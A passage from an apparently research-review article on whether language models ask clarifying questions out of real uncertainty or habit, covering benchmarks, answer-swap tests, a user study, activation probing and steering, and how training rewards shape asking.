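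The table gives the share of relevant facts and of twins that each model asked about before submitting its first plan. Tang and colleagues report the 17 large tasks separately for three of the models.

| Model | Relevant facts | Twins | Relevant facts, large tasks | Twins, large tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39% | 27% | 24% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36% | 31% | 28% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36% | 29% | 15% | 17% |
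| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2% | 0% | – | – |

The three models that asked regularly favoured relevant facts by only 5 to 12 percentage points. If a question about a relevant fact counts as a hit and one about a twin as a false alarm, GPT-6.1 Sol has a d′ of about 0.33. The preference almost disappeared on the large tasks, although GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task there, compared with 3 to 8 on the smaller ones. Each model attempted each task only once, so the small differences are uncertain.

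These results show that the models targeted their questions poorly, but not that the questions were formulaic. The regret of a twin usually depends on the value of the hidden fact, which the agent doesn't know before asking. A 9:00 deadline for vehicle 2 might well have changed the plan, so asking about the deadline could be reasonable even though the answer turned out not to matter. Even an ideal agent would therefore ask about some twins. Tang and colleagues suggest testing an agent that ranks its questions by regret, which would show how large a preference for relevant facts an agent can achieve.

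They score the first plan because later plans reveal less about asking. GLM-5.3 Flash asked an average of 0.6 questions per task, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans, since a rejection indicates that something is wrong. The choice of operator also matters. In 79 sessions, 19 human operators replying to a wrong plan left out the fact that would correct it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The main tests used a simulated operator adjusted to match the human replies.

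### How much a question narrows the options

In a guessing game, the model has to distinguish between all the remaining candidates, so researchers can score a question by how much it narrows them down. This score, called information gain, is the entropy before the question minus the entropy after the answer. With N equally likely candidates, the entropy is log₂ N, so 16 candidates give 4 bits.

A yes-or-no question that splits the 16 candidates evenly leaves eight whatever the answer. Entropy falls from 4 bits to 3, a gain of 1 bit. A question that names a single candidate gains all 4 bits if the answer is yes, but this happens only once in 16 times. If the answer is no, 15 candidates remain and the gain is 4 − log₂ 15, or about 0.09 bits. The expected gain is

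(1/16) × 4 + (15/16) × 0.09 ≈ 0.34 bits.

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, used this measure in a game where models had up to 30 turns to identify one of the world's 40 largest cities. Reasoning made a large difference when the models could not see the list of remaining cities. Qwen3-8B found the city in 94% of games with reasoning and 8% without it, and its average gain per turn was 0.41 bits with reasoning and 0.17 without. When it could see the list, its average gain was 0.65 bits with reasoning and 0.42 without.

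The researchers also extracted the questions that the model considered in its reasoning. Without the list, Qwen3-8B considered about ten per turn but chose the most informative one on only 19% of turns. The best questions would have gained 0.94 bits on average, more than twice as much as the chosen ones. This comparison is harsh because it seems to score each question by what it would have gained for the actual secret city. If the city is Cairo, "Is it Cairo?" counts as the best question, although it is usually a poor one to ask. Results from a larger Qwen model with the list in view suggest that the scoring works this way, because its best questions gained an average of 1.40 bits, and a yes-or-no question has an expected gain of at most 1 bit.

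Information gain fell as the number of candidates shrank. This drop was not mathematically inevitable, since a question that separates two remaining candidates still gains a full bit. Late questions also reveal more about whether a model is following a script. "Is it in Asia?" is a good opening question whatever the secret city is, so a model can learn to ask it by rote, but a good tenth question has to depend on the previous nine answers.

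Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, found a similar slowdown in a game of twenty questions. They also built problems in which a model needs exactly k missing facts to determine the answer. In the logic problems, models almost always judged that something was missing, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. When models had to select the facts they needed, none chose the exact set in more than 40% of cases with two missing facts or 20% with three. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only modestly. The models could solve the problems once they had all the facts, so their difficulty was in working out what to ask.

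When one fact was missing, models that asked better questions in their first three tended to obtain enough information (a correlation of 0.60 across models). When three facts were missing, this correlation vanished, but the quality of questions from the fourth turn onwards still predicted success.

Huang and colleagues then looked at the reasoning that models wrote before their first question. When more of the facts considered in that reasoning were ones the model needed, it was more likely to follow a useless first question with a useful second one. Acknowledging in general terms that information was missing made almost no difference. Written reasoning may not reflect everything that influences a model, but this result suggests that models recover when they have identified a specific gap, which a learned habit of asking would not help them do.

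### Knowing when to stop

Each useful answer reduces uncertainty, so a model that asks because it is uncertain should stop once the remaining uncertainty no longer justifies another question, while one following a learned pattern may stop after its usual number of questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used RegretBench to test when models stop asking. In this benchmark, a simulated user has one of several possible intentions, and the model may ask up to five questions.

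The reward for a dialogue is 1 if the model identifies the right intention and 0 if it does not, minus penalties for the length of the model's output and for faults such as redundant questions. Regret is the reward of a reference planner minus the model's reward. The benchmark normalises regret by dividing it by how much more reward the planner gets than it would by answering immediately. A normalised regret of 0 means that the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means that it did no better than an immediate answer.

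| Model | Questions per dialogue | Right intention | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.4 | 84% | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2 | 79% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.1 | 80% | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 0.0 | 39% | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 4.1 | 74% | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout identified the right intention about equally often, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions. K2-Think V2 asked close to the maximum number of questions and was less accurate than either. Its extreme regret score comes mostly from long output, since it asked 3.4 times as many questions as GPT-4.1 but its penalty for length was 40 times as large. The number of questions is therefore a better measure of when a model stops asking than the regret score.

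Ta and colleagues also varied how the simulated user replied. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked an average of 1.1 questions per dialogue when the user was cooperative, 2.0 when the user was vague and 2.3 when the user gave contradictory answers. Llama 4 Maverick's averages were 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5. These increases are what we would expect if models ask because they are uncertain, since unhelpful answers leave the user's intention unclear. A model that asked a fixed number of questions would not have changed. But the models could also have learned to ask another question after phrases such as "I'm not sure". Every request in RegretBench is recognisably ambiguous, so the benchmark is better for testing when models stop asking than whether they should have asked at all.

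Other studies found that models stop asking questions too early. The models in Huang and colleagues' study often answered before they had enough information, which fits their tendency to underestimate how much was missing. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained models to ask more effective questions, but the models asked too few when they could choose when to stop. They recovered less information than when they had to ask a number of questions matched to the number of missing details. A model that stops early may still be acting on its own uncertainty, if that uncertainty is lower than it should be.

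### Swapping the answer

After a model has asked a good question, a tester still has to find out whether the answer makes any difference. The answer-swap test does this by changing only the answer. A dialogue from PACIFIC, a set of conversations about company accounts, provides an example. A user asks for the percentage change in net sales between 2018 and 2019, and the assistant asks which product category the user means. The test then has four steps:

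1. Save the dialogue up to and including the model's question, and make three copies.
2. Add "Frozen Kefir" to the first copy, "Drinkable Kefir" to the second and an irrelevant reply, such as "The report is easy to read", to the third.
3. Have the model continue each copy several times with the same settings.
4. Compare the outputs. Sales of frozen kefir rose by 12.8% and sales of drinkable kefir fell by 8.5%, so the first two copies should lead to these figures. After the irrelevant reply, the model should ask again, give figures for several categories or state which category it has assumed.

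Let x_A be the output that answer A calls for. A simple measure of use is

P(x_A | answer A) − P(x_A | answer B).

Suppose a model gives the figure for frozen kefir 80% of the time, whichever category the user names. A tester who tries only the first answer would find the model fairly accurate, but its score is zero. Testing with the irrelevant reply reveals a different failure, in which the model treats any reply as permission to continue.

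In a related experiment, Huang and colleagues gave the same completed question-and-answer dialogue to different models and had each guess the secret. Stronger models identified it more often, so some failures came from poor use of the answers rather than poor questions. The answer-swap test keeps the model fixed and changes the answer, which shows whether that model's behavior depends on the answer.

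*Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) uses PACIFIC to separate the decision to ask from the answer that follows. The study fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Before fine-tuning, the models asked for clarification on at most 5% of the ambiguous questions. Afterwards, Llama asked on 68% of them and Qwen on 71%, while both asked on only about 1% of the clear questions (d′ of 2.7 for Llama and 2.9 for Qwen). But when the models correctly asked for clarification, Llama's final answer was right only 28% of the time and Qwen's only 18%.

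Su and Healey conclude that the main weakness is interpreting the user's reply, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The simulated user gave the missing information only if the model's question matched a reference question, and otherwise replied "irrelevant". A wrong final answer could therefore come from a bad question or from failing to use the reply. The trained models also answered only 38% and 36% of the clear questions correctly, so many of their errors may have come from reading tables or doing arithmetic, which clear questions also require.

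A model may ask because it needs the answer and then fail to use it. Failure on an answer-swap test is therefore weaker evidence than success, which shows that the answer affects what the model does. A model may fail because its question was formulaic or because the task is too hard. Both explanations are also possible for the colour-grid games, in which people's answers did not improve a model's accuracy. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by putting the answer into the original request, as Ask2Decide does when it supplies all the facts. If the model succeeds with the complete request but ignores the same fact when it comes as a reply, the difficulty of the task can't explain the failure.

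Some newer models have little trouble using the answer. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) gave models 540 tasks in which they had to intervene, for example by asking a question, and wait for feedback before acting. OpenAI's Astra completed 535 of them, compared with 539 when it received predetermined feedback directly. Most of Claude 5 Sonnet's failures came before it had an answer to use, often because it acted without waiting for a reply. The instructions spelled out the two-step procedure, so these results show that Astra can use an answer, but not that it would have asked unprompted.

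### How being asked affects people

Clarifying questions also affect how carefully people check the response that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 participants used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half received recommendations straight away. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements.

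In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user would install it or have someone else do it. A faulty recommendation followed the user's answer but proposed a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the error by comparing the recommendation with the requirements on the screen.

| | No questions | Two questions |
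|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time evaluating it afterwards | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they did not report significantly more trust in the assistant. They named the error in fewer of the faulty recommendations (30% compared with 38%), though this difference was not statistically significant.

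The acceptance rates suggest that the questions changed people's threshold for accepting a recommendation more than their ability to recognise a good one. People who had answered questions accepted more recommendations, both correct and faulty. If accepting a correct recommendation counts as a hit and accepting a faulty one as a false alarm, d′ is 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them. Accepting more recommendations saves time when they are usually right but lets more errors through when they are not.

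The effect was stronger for the parts of a decision that the assistant had asked about. When the error was in one of those parts, such as the late delivery of the lock, participants accepted 60% of the recommendations and named the error in 23% of cases. When the error was elsewhere, they accepted 43% and named the error in 37% of cases.

A question that a model asks only out of habit could reduce checking in the same way without improving the recommendation. Zheng and colleagues did not test this. Participants rated the questions in their study about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and the recommendations followed the answers. They offer two explanations for the reduced checking. Answering a question may make people feel that the matter is settled, in which case a formulaic question would have a similar effect. Or people may relax when they see their own choice in the recommendation, in which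 case a question whose answer the model ignores should reduce checking less. An experiment could separate the two by asking all participants the same questions but giving some of them recommendations that do not depend on their answers.

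## What do the model's internal activations show about why it asks?

Behavioural tests infer why a model asks from the requests it receives and the replies it gives. If the model's parameters are public, researchers can also examine the calculations in between. A language model splits a request into tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces several thousand numbers for every token, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. If a model asks because it is uncertain about the request, some of these activations must encode that uncertainty when the model chooses between asking and answering.

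A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property of the request from the activations. For activations h, it calculates

P(ambiguous) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ converts any number into a probability, and training on labelled requests sets the weights w and the constant b. Steering adds a direction v to the activations, with strength α:

h′ = h + αv.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. A researcher could save the activations from the Santa query that omits the year, insert them into a run on the version that includes it, and see whether the model asks which film the user means.

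A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, while steering and patching can show that the information affects the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that a model may represent information in a layer without using it for its final prediction. A model's activations might record that a request lacks a year while its decision to ask depends only on the request's length. *Structured but Silent* (2026) found a similar gap when it tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could classify the capabilities a query requires. On 29.6% of 920 queries, probes got all three labels right and the model's written classification did not. The reverse happened on only 3.6%.

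### A few neurons that separate ambiguous from clear questions

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of question ambiguity in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They paired ambiguous questions with clear rewrites from two datasets, AmbigQA and SituatedQA. One AmbigQA rewrite adds "NBA" to a question about the most valuable player at the 2018 All-Star game. In SituatedQA, where answers depend on time or place, one rewrite adds "in Russia" to "Who was the president in 1989?" For each dataset, the team trained probes on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions and tested them on 1,000 of each.

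The probes use the activations after layer 14, averaged over all the tokens in the question. The researchers call each number in these activations a neuron. To find the neurons that mattered most, they ranked them by the size of their weights in the probe, then added random noise to the highest-ranked ones and looked for a sharp drop in the probe's accuracy. This identified one neuron in Mistral, one in Gemma and three in Llama. They then trained new probes on these neurons alone.

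| Model | Neurons selected | AmbigQA: all neurons / selected only | SituatedQA: all neurons / selected only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 93.3% / 90.3% | 94.1% / 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 90.7% / 88.6% | 95.4% / 94.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 95.3% / 92.0% | 97.1% / 96.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, and the same models scored only 47 to 60% when prompted to identify the ambiguous questions. The selected neurons were the same for both datasets, and probes trained on one dataset also worked well on the other. Accuracy levelled off before layer 5, and accuracy with Gemma's single neuron passed 90% by layer 2.

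Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode ambiguity early and in a compact form. But a clear rewrite adds detail, so it is usually longer than the ambiguous question. When activations are averaged over tokens, a single neuron's average can easily depend on length. Suppose a neuron has a value of 300 at the first token and about 0 at the others. Its average is about 30 for a 10-token question and about 20 for a 15-token one, so a cut-off of 25 separates the two. Many language models have neurons like this. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a few fixed positions with very large, nearly constant values at the start of a text.

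Length would explain why one neuron is enough, why the same neuron works on both datasets and why the signal appears so early. Zhang and colleagues report no test with questions of equal length, so this explanation remains possible. Transfer between the datasets does not rule it out, because the clear questions in both are rewrites with added detail. On 1,000 mostly clear questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, the selected neurons classified 89 to 98% as clear. Quiz questions tend to be longer than search queries, so a length detector could have done the same. Leaving the first token out of the average would be an easy way to test the length explanation.

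In the noise test, the researchers added noise to the activations that the probe received and measured the probe's accuracy. The test therefore shows what the probe relies on, not whether the models themselves rely on these neurons.

### Ruling out the wording of the dataset

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) used stricter controls. The researchers trained probes to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in six newer models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is chance. Within a single dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98.

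Four of their controls would also suit studies of ambiguity:

- **A classifier that sees only the words.** If it matches the probe, the activations may add nothing to the wording. For two sets of questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, a word-count classifier reached 0.94.
- **Minimal pairs.** In one set, each question appears with two contexts. In the unanswerable version, the team replaced a paragraph the model needs with a similar one that lacks the answer. On these pairs, the word-count classifier fell to 0.48.
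- **Transfer to a different dataset.** Probes trained on one set of maths problems with missing quantities scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another. Between two sets of reading questions, the range was 0.77 to 0.90.
- **Shuffled labels.** Probes trained on randomly reassigned labels scored 0.47 to 0.52, as they should if the method itself creates no signal.

Together, these results are good evidence that the models' activations carry information about missing facts beyond what word counts capture. Transfer between different kinds of unanswerability was much less stable. Probes trained on the maths problems and tested on one of the reading sets, or the reverse, scored from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the model and the direction of transfer. The models may therefore have no single signal for missing information that could underlie every clarifying question.

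Probes also performed poorly in dialogue, where models would normally ask clarifying questions. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals one requirement at a time, and labelled each turn by whether the model had enough information. In three of the four models tested, probes trained on single questions did no better than chance in the middle and late layers, and sometimes much worse. New probes trained on the conversations scored about 0.93, but so did a rule based only on how far the conversation had progressed. When the researchers compared only turns with the same turn number, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81, and a classifier given only the user's words scored 0.79.

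The team then used the dialogue probe to decide when a model should ask. Whenever the probe indicated missing information, a fixed prompt told the model to ask one clarifying question. Between 74% and 88% of these prompts came at turns where information was missing, compared with 54% to 58% of prompts at random turns. Yet the prompts significantly improved final results in only two of the four models and worsened them in one. Better detection would have added little, because prompting based on the true labels gave success rates at most 0.08 higher than prompting based on the probe. The experiment shows that a probe can be useful, but not why models ask on their own, because the researchers set the rule that turned the probe's signal into a question.

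### Steering towards abstention

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their selected neurons affect behaviour by steering the models on 500 ambiguous questions per dataset, all of which the models had originally answered directly. The table shows the share of responses that changed to abstention.

| Model | AmbigQA: selected neurons / all neurons | SituatedQA: selected neurons / all neurons |
|---|---|---|
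| Mistral 7B | 18% / 69% | 24% / 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% / 63% | 50% / 93% |
| Gemma 7B | 13% / 54% | 12% / 57% |

Steering in the opposite direction made the models answer 17 to 56% of the ambiguous questions on which they had originally abstained. Changing one to three neurons out of thousands can therefore change whether these models answer.

Steering changed whether the models abstained, but the study does not show that it made them ask clarifying questions. GPT-4.1, which judged the replies, put requests for clarification and refusals in the same category. None of the three steered replies printed in the paper contains a question. Mistral replied that the answer depends on the context. Llama replied that it could not search for a specific video, and Gemma replied that it had no access to real-time information; neither of these two replies mentions ambiguity.

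The way the team built the steering direction may explain this. They compared activations on 100 ambiguous questions where the model had abstained with activations on 100 clear questions that it had answered. The two groups therefore differ in whether the model was about to answer, as well as in ambiguity. The team also added a suffix to the inputs to reinforce the intended style of response. The direction could therefore represent "decline to answer" and have the same effect without making the model less certain of what the user means.

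Two controls would help separate these possibilities. The first is to steer in random directions of the same size, since any large disturbance may make a model hesitate. The second is to steer on complete requests. If the model starts asking about those too, steering has probably made it more likely to ask without making it better at recognizing when a question is needed. Zhang and colleagues report neither control. They checked that a classifier based on the selected neurons rarely marks clear questions as ambiguous, but not how steering affects responses to clear questions.

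Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, built the second control into their measure. They took the average difference between activations on ambiguous sentences and on their clear rewrites, and used it to steer models that had to judge whether a sentence was ambiguous. Let Δ be the change in the log-odds of "Yes" when the steering switches from the clear to the ambiguous direction. Their measure is

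selectivity = average Δ on ambiguous sentences − average Δ on clear sentences.

This measure differs from d′ because it compares how far steering moves the model's judgment on the two kinds of sentence. The effect was selective but weak, and strongest in the lower-middle layers. Steering also produced false alarms. In one example, it led a model to call a question about "the current Dalai Lama" slightly ambiguous on the grounds that several people have held the title. Nikas and colleagues do not claim to have found the model's own representation of ambiguity, and they did not measure whether the models asked clarifying questions.

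Another of their experiments shows why comparing against random directions matters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on question answering, with a penalty for changing its activations outside the ambiguity directions. On AmbigQA, this lowered the model's calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, from 0.54 to 0.09. The same procedure with random directions lowered the error to 0.14, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.13, so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. They used random directions as a control only for the fine-tuning, not for the steering.

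### When steering produces questions in the wrong cases

In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) steered three vision-language models of about 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2) towards asking. If a picture shows several people, "What is the man holding?" may have more than one answer. The desired response was a clarifying question on one dataset, ClearVQA, and a list of answers covering each possible person or object on the other, AQuA.

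The team made the steering direction from pairs of responses to the same picture and question, one that acknowledged the ambiguity and one that assumed a single reading. In the main version, both responses appeared as options A and B, and the two texts differed only in the letter chosen at the end, so the direction could have encoded the letter. A check ruled this out. In the steered layers, the direction separated the two kinds of response almost perfectly but separated the two letters no better than chance. Because both texts contain the same ambiguous question, the direction captures a way of responding, not whether a question is ambiguous.

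Steering alone did little, and all three models still asked clarifying questions less than 20% of the time. Steering had a much larger effect when combined with a prompt to ask when a question is ambiguous. Qwen3-VL asked about 44% of the ambiguous ClearVQA questions with the prompt alone and 92% with both. But the share of all ClearVQA questions that it handled appropriately, by asking about ambiguous ones and answering clear ones, fell from 63% to 51%, because steering made it ask about almost everything. These figures imply that it gave a proper direct answer to only about 10 to 22% of the clear questions.

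AmbiSteer, the full method, adds a linear classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous. The method steers the model towards asking or listing if the classifier predicts ambiguity, and away from both otherwise. The next table shows the results averaged over the three models and both datasets, with d′ calculated from the averages.

| Method | Asked or listed, ambiguous | Asked or listed, clear | d′ | Handled appropriately |
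|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and steering | 86% | 66% | 0.7 | 59% |
| AmbiSteer | 74% | 17% | 1.6 | 77% |

With the prompt alone, the models handled about 62% of questions appropriately, slightly more than with the prompt and steering together. The improvement in selectivity therefore comes from the classifier, which reads Qwen3-VL's activations even when the method steers InternVL3.5 or Molmo2. Those two models can thus ask in the right cases because of a signal from a different model, regardless of their own uncertainty. The method is useful for controlling a system, but it can't show whether the two models use a similar signal without steering.

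Riedler and colleagues trained one classifier for each layer of Qwen3-VL. On ClearVQA, accuracy rose from 64% at layer 0 to 80% at layer 22, and the chosen classifier scored 77% on new questions. A classifier given only the words of the question scored 59%, so the deeper layers added a good deal, as expected when ambiguity depends on the picture. On AQuA, accuracy was already 89% at layer 0 and rose only to 95%. The words alone gave 84% on new questions, so the AQuA classifier probably relies heavily on wording.

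The study's random control only randomises whether to steer towards or away from asking, not the activation direction itself. Human ratings of AQuA responses also show that steering can produce a response with the right form but inaccurate content. Of each model's 50 rated responses to ambiguous questions, between 9 and 16 listed several possibilities, as intended, but described the picture wrongly.

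### Are ambiguity and underspecification different inside the model?

A word with two separate meanings may need different processing from a general word that covers several specific things. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) tested this in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, using small GPT-2 models that they trained from scratch on recipes and children's stories. They replaced pairs of words with a single invented word. Some pairs were unrelated, so that "structalade" meant either "structure" or "marmalade", and others were related, so that "papango" covered both "mango" and "papaya". In the models they probed, half of the original words stayed in the training text.

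The researchers then gave the models sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one", and versions ending with "the other marmalade". They measured how far the second ending moved the activations towards those for a sentence about marmalade. For words with two unrelated meanings, the activations shifted towards the right meaning in the middle layers, but for general words like "papango", naming the specific fruit made no difference.

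This may mean that a language model has to resolve an ambiguity to continue a text but can do so without making a general term more specific. Regneri and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation: the models represent "mango", "papaya" and "papango" so similarly that any shift would be hard to detect. The models were tiny, and the study did not measure whether they asked questions.

Underspecification in their sense is a property of words, whereas "book a flight to London" leaves out facts an agent needs. The results don't directly apply to such requests, but they suggest how steering or probing could fail. If models treat ambiguous wording and missing facts differently, a direction learned from ambiguous questions may not detect a missing budget. A researcher would need to test each separately before calling a direction a general signal of uncertainty about the request.

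### A signal that researchers have traced to a response

Research on unfamiliar names shows more fully how an internal signal can lead to a response. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler directions. They found some directions that became active when a model recognised a name, such as an athlete's or a film's, and others that did so when it didn't. Strengthening the "unknown" directions could make a chat model decline questions about names it knew, while strengthening the "known" ones could make it invent facts about unfamiliar names. The researchers originally found these directions in the version of the model that had not yet been trained for chat, which suggests that chat training connected an existing signal to a new response. Fine-tuning could connect uncertainty about a request to clarifying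 questions in the same way.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced more of the path from reading a name to answering or declining in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress that default, and the model answers. The made-up name Michael Batkin doesn't suppress it, so the model declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during a question about which sport Batkin plays, the model made up an answer.

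These studies make uncertainty-driven asking more plausible, because they show that a signal about a model's own knowledge can control whether it answers. But an unfamiliar name indicates that the model lacks knowledge, which the user often cannot supply. The query about Santa contains only a familiar title, so recognition might encourage the model to answer without asking which film the user means. Recognition can also be misleading. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write, apparently because it recognized his name but did not know his papers. If a similar signal of how familiar a request looks controlled asking, the model would be asking from a surface pattern.

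The setting is also much simpler than most situations in which a model might ask for clarification. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of this kind, including Anthropic's, come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An agent's decision about whether to interrupt a user halfway through a long task is much harder to trace.

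### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The calendar request "Can you move it to Thursday?" makes a suitable minimal pair because its wording is the same whether Tuesday has two meetings (the incomplete version) or one meeting and a birthday (the complete version). If the entries contain the same number of tokens, the researcher can match the activations position by position.

The experiment would have five steps:

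1. Measure the model's uncertainty without letting it ask, for example by making it choose an entry and recording how its probability spreads over the two.
2. Find a direction u, of length 1, that follows this measured uncertainty across many requests. Short and long requests should be equally common at each level of uncertainty, and u should also work on a new dataset.
3. Choose a layer before the one where a probe can read the decision to ask. In a later layer, patching may simply copy that decision.
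4. Run both versions and copy only the part of the activations that lies along u.
5. Measure how much the log-odds of asking change, and repeat with random directions and with a direction that tracks a cue such as length.

If h_I and h_C are the activations for the incomplete and complete versions, the patched activations for the complete version are

h′ = h_C + [u · (h_I − h_C)] u.

Let L be the log-odds of asking. The share of the difference that the patch reproduces is

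R = (L_patched − L_C) / (L_I − L_C).

Suppose the model asks 5% of the time in the complete version and 88% in the incomplete one, which gives log-odds of about −3 and 2. If the patch raises asking from 5% to 73%, the new log-odds are about 1, and R is 4/5, or 0.8. The uncertainty direction would account for most of the difference, even though the patch changes neither the wording of the request nor the calendar in the prompt.

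The two explanations predict different results:

| Change to the activations | If uncertainty drives asking | If a surface pattern drives asking |
|---|---|---|
| Add the uncertainty signal to the complete version | Asks more | Little change |
| Remove it from the incomplete version | Asks less | Little change |
| Add the cue signal to the complete version | Little change | Asks more |
| Add a random direction of the same size | Little change | Little change |

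A model that uses both would respond to both signals, and R would give a rough estimate of how much each contributes.

The first row alone would not show that u carries uncertainty, because a direction that simply triggers the words of a question would also make the model ask more. The researcher should therefore require the patched model to choose an entry again. If u carries uncertainty, the model's probability should now be more evenly spread over the two entries. If the model asks more but still chooses the same entry with full confidence, u triggers the form of a question without making the model uncertain.

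The second row tests whether appropriate questions depend on the signal. If the model stops asking them but still handles complete requests normally, that is strong evidence that they do. If it keeps asking them, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may represent the same uncertainty in more than one place. The researcher could then patch several layers or directions together. Large changes can push activations into states that no real request would produce, so the patches should stay within the range seen in ordinary runs.

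None of the ambiguity studies above ran this experiment. Zhang and colleagues changed whether models abstained, but used a direction that mixed ambiguity with abstention. Nikas and colleagues started from minimal pairs but measured ambiguity judgments. Riedler and colleagues measured clarifying questions, but steered with a direction derived from response styles. Kamiński and colleagues planned a steering test but did not run it, and they state that their results do not show that the signal they found causes models to abstain.

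## What happens to asking when the training reward changes?

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, so a new reward can eliminate a model's clarifying questions or make them more common. If a request has two readings, the likelier with probability p, and training rewards only a correct answer in the first reply, then guessing the likelier reading earns p on average and asking earns 0. Guessing is better however uncertain the model is, so a model trained this way should stop asking.

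Now suppose that the conversation continues after a question. A correct final answer adds 1 to the reward, each question subtracts 0.1, and the developers add a bonus of 0.2 per question because they want the model to ask more. Asking once and then answering correctly gives 1 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1, while answering immediately gives p on average. Asking gives a higher reward even at p = 1, when the model has nothing to find out, and asking five questions before a correct answer would give 1.5.

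With a cost c and a bonus b, asking once is better than answering at once when

p < 1 − c + b.

With c = 0.1, a small bonus of 0.05 only raises the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.95, and training still rewards the model for telling clear requests from unclear ones. Once the bonus exceeds c, training no longer rewards that distinction.

A penalty for wrong answers can keep a model asking clarifying questions even if training scores only the first reply. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses w, and a question earns 0, then a guess with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p)w on average. Asking is therefore better when p is below w/(1 + w), which is 0.5 for w = 1 and 0.8 for w = 4.

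Many recent studies train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same request and compares their rewards. A response with reward r gets the score (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group of eight responses has four correct answers, three wrong answers and one question, and correct answers earn 1 while everything else earns 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the question scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, and training makes it less likely. If all seven answers are wrong, every response earns 0 and the group provides no training signal. The reward therefore directly discourages questions only on requests where guessing sometimes works, although the effect may spread to other requests.

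A model that asks because it is uncertain would also change under these rewards, so a change in how often it asks does not show why it asked before. Restoring the incentive to ask is a more informative test. Suppose a model asks about 60% of the time when requests are unclear and 10% when they are clear (a d′, or selectivity, of 1.5), and almost never asks after training on single replies. A researcher then tells it that questions are welcome and wrong guesses do harm. If the rates return to 60% and 10%, training had raised the threshold for asking and left selectivity intact. If they are instead 60% and 50%, d′ is only about 0.25, and the model can still produce questions but barely distinguishes unclear requests from clear ones.

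The researcher could also restore the incentive to ask with a little further training, but long training could teach selective asking from scratch. Retraining on one kind of request and testing on others is safer.

### Preference data in which questions lose

Before developers widely rewarded models for correct answers, they shaped much of chatbots' behaviour with preference data, in which a person or a model compares two responses and training favours the preferred one. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) studied how such training affects models' questions. The researchers took 100 conversations each from emotional support, language teaching and persuasion, and had models write the next message in place of the human supporter, teacher or persuader. In emotional support, humans asked for clarification in about 3% of their messages and GPT-3.5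 never did. In teaching, the rates were 3.8% for humans and 0.6% for GPT-3.5.

UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, suggests a possible reason. Questions appeared in 13.8% of preferred responses and 18.4% of rejected ones. This count includes every kind of question, even polite offers of more help, so it is only indirect evidence about clarifying questions.

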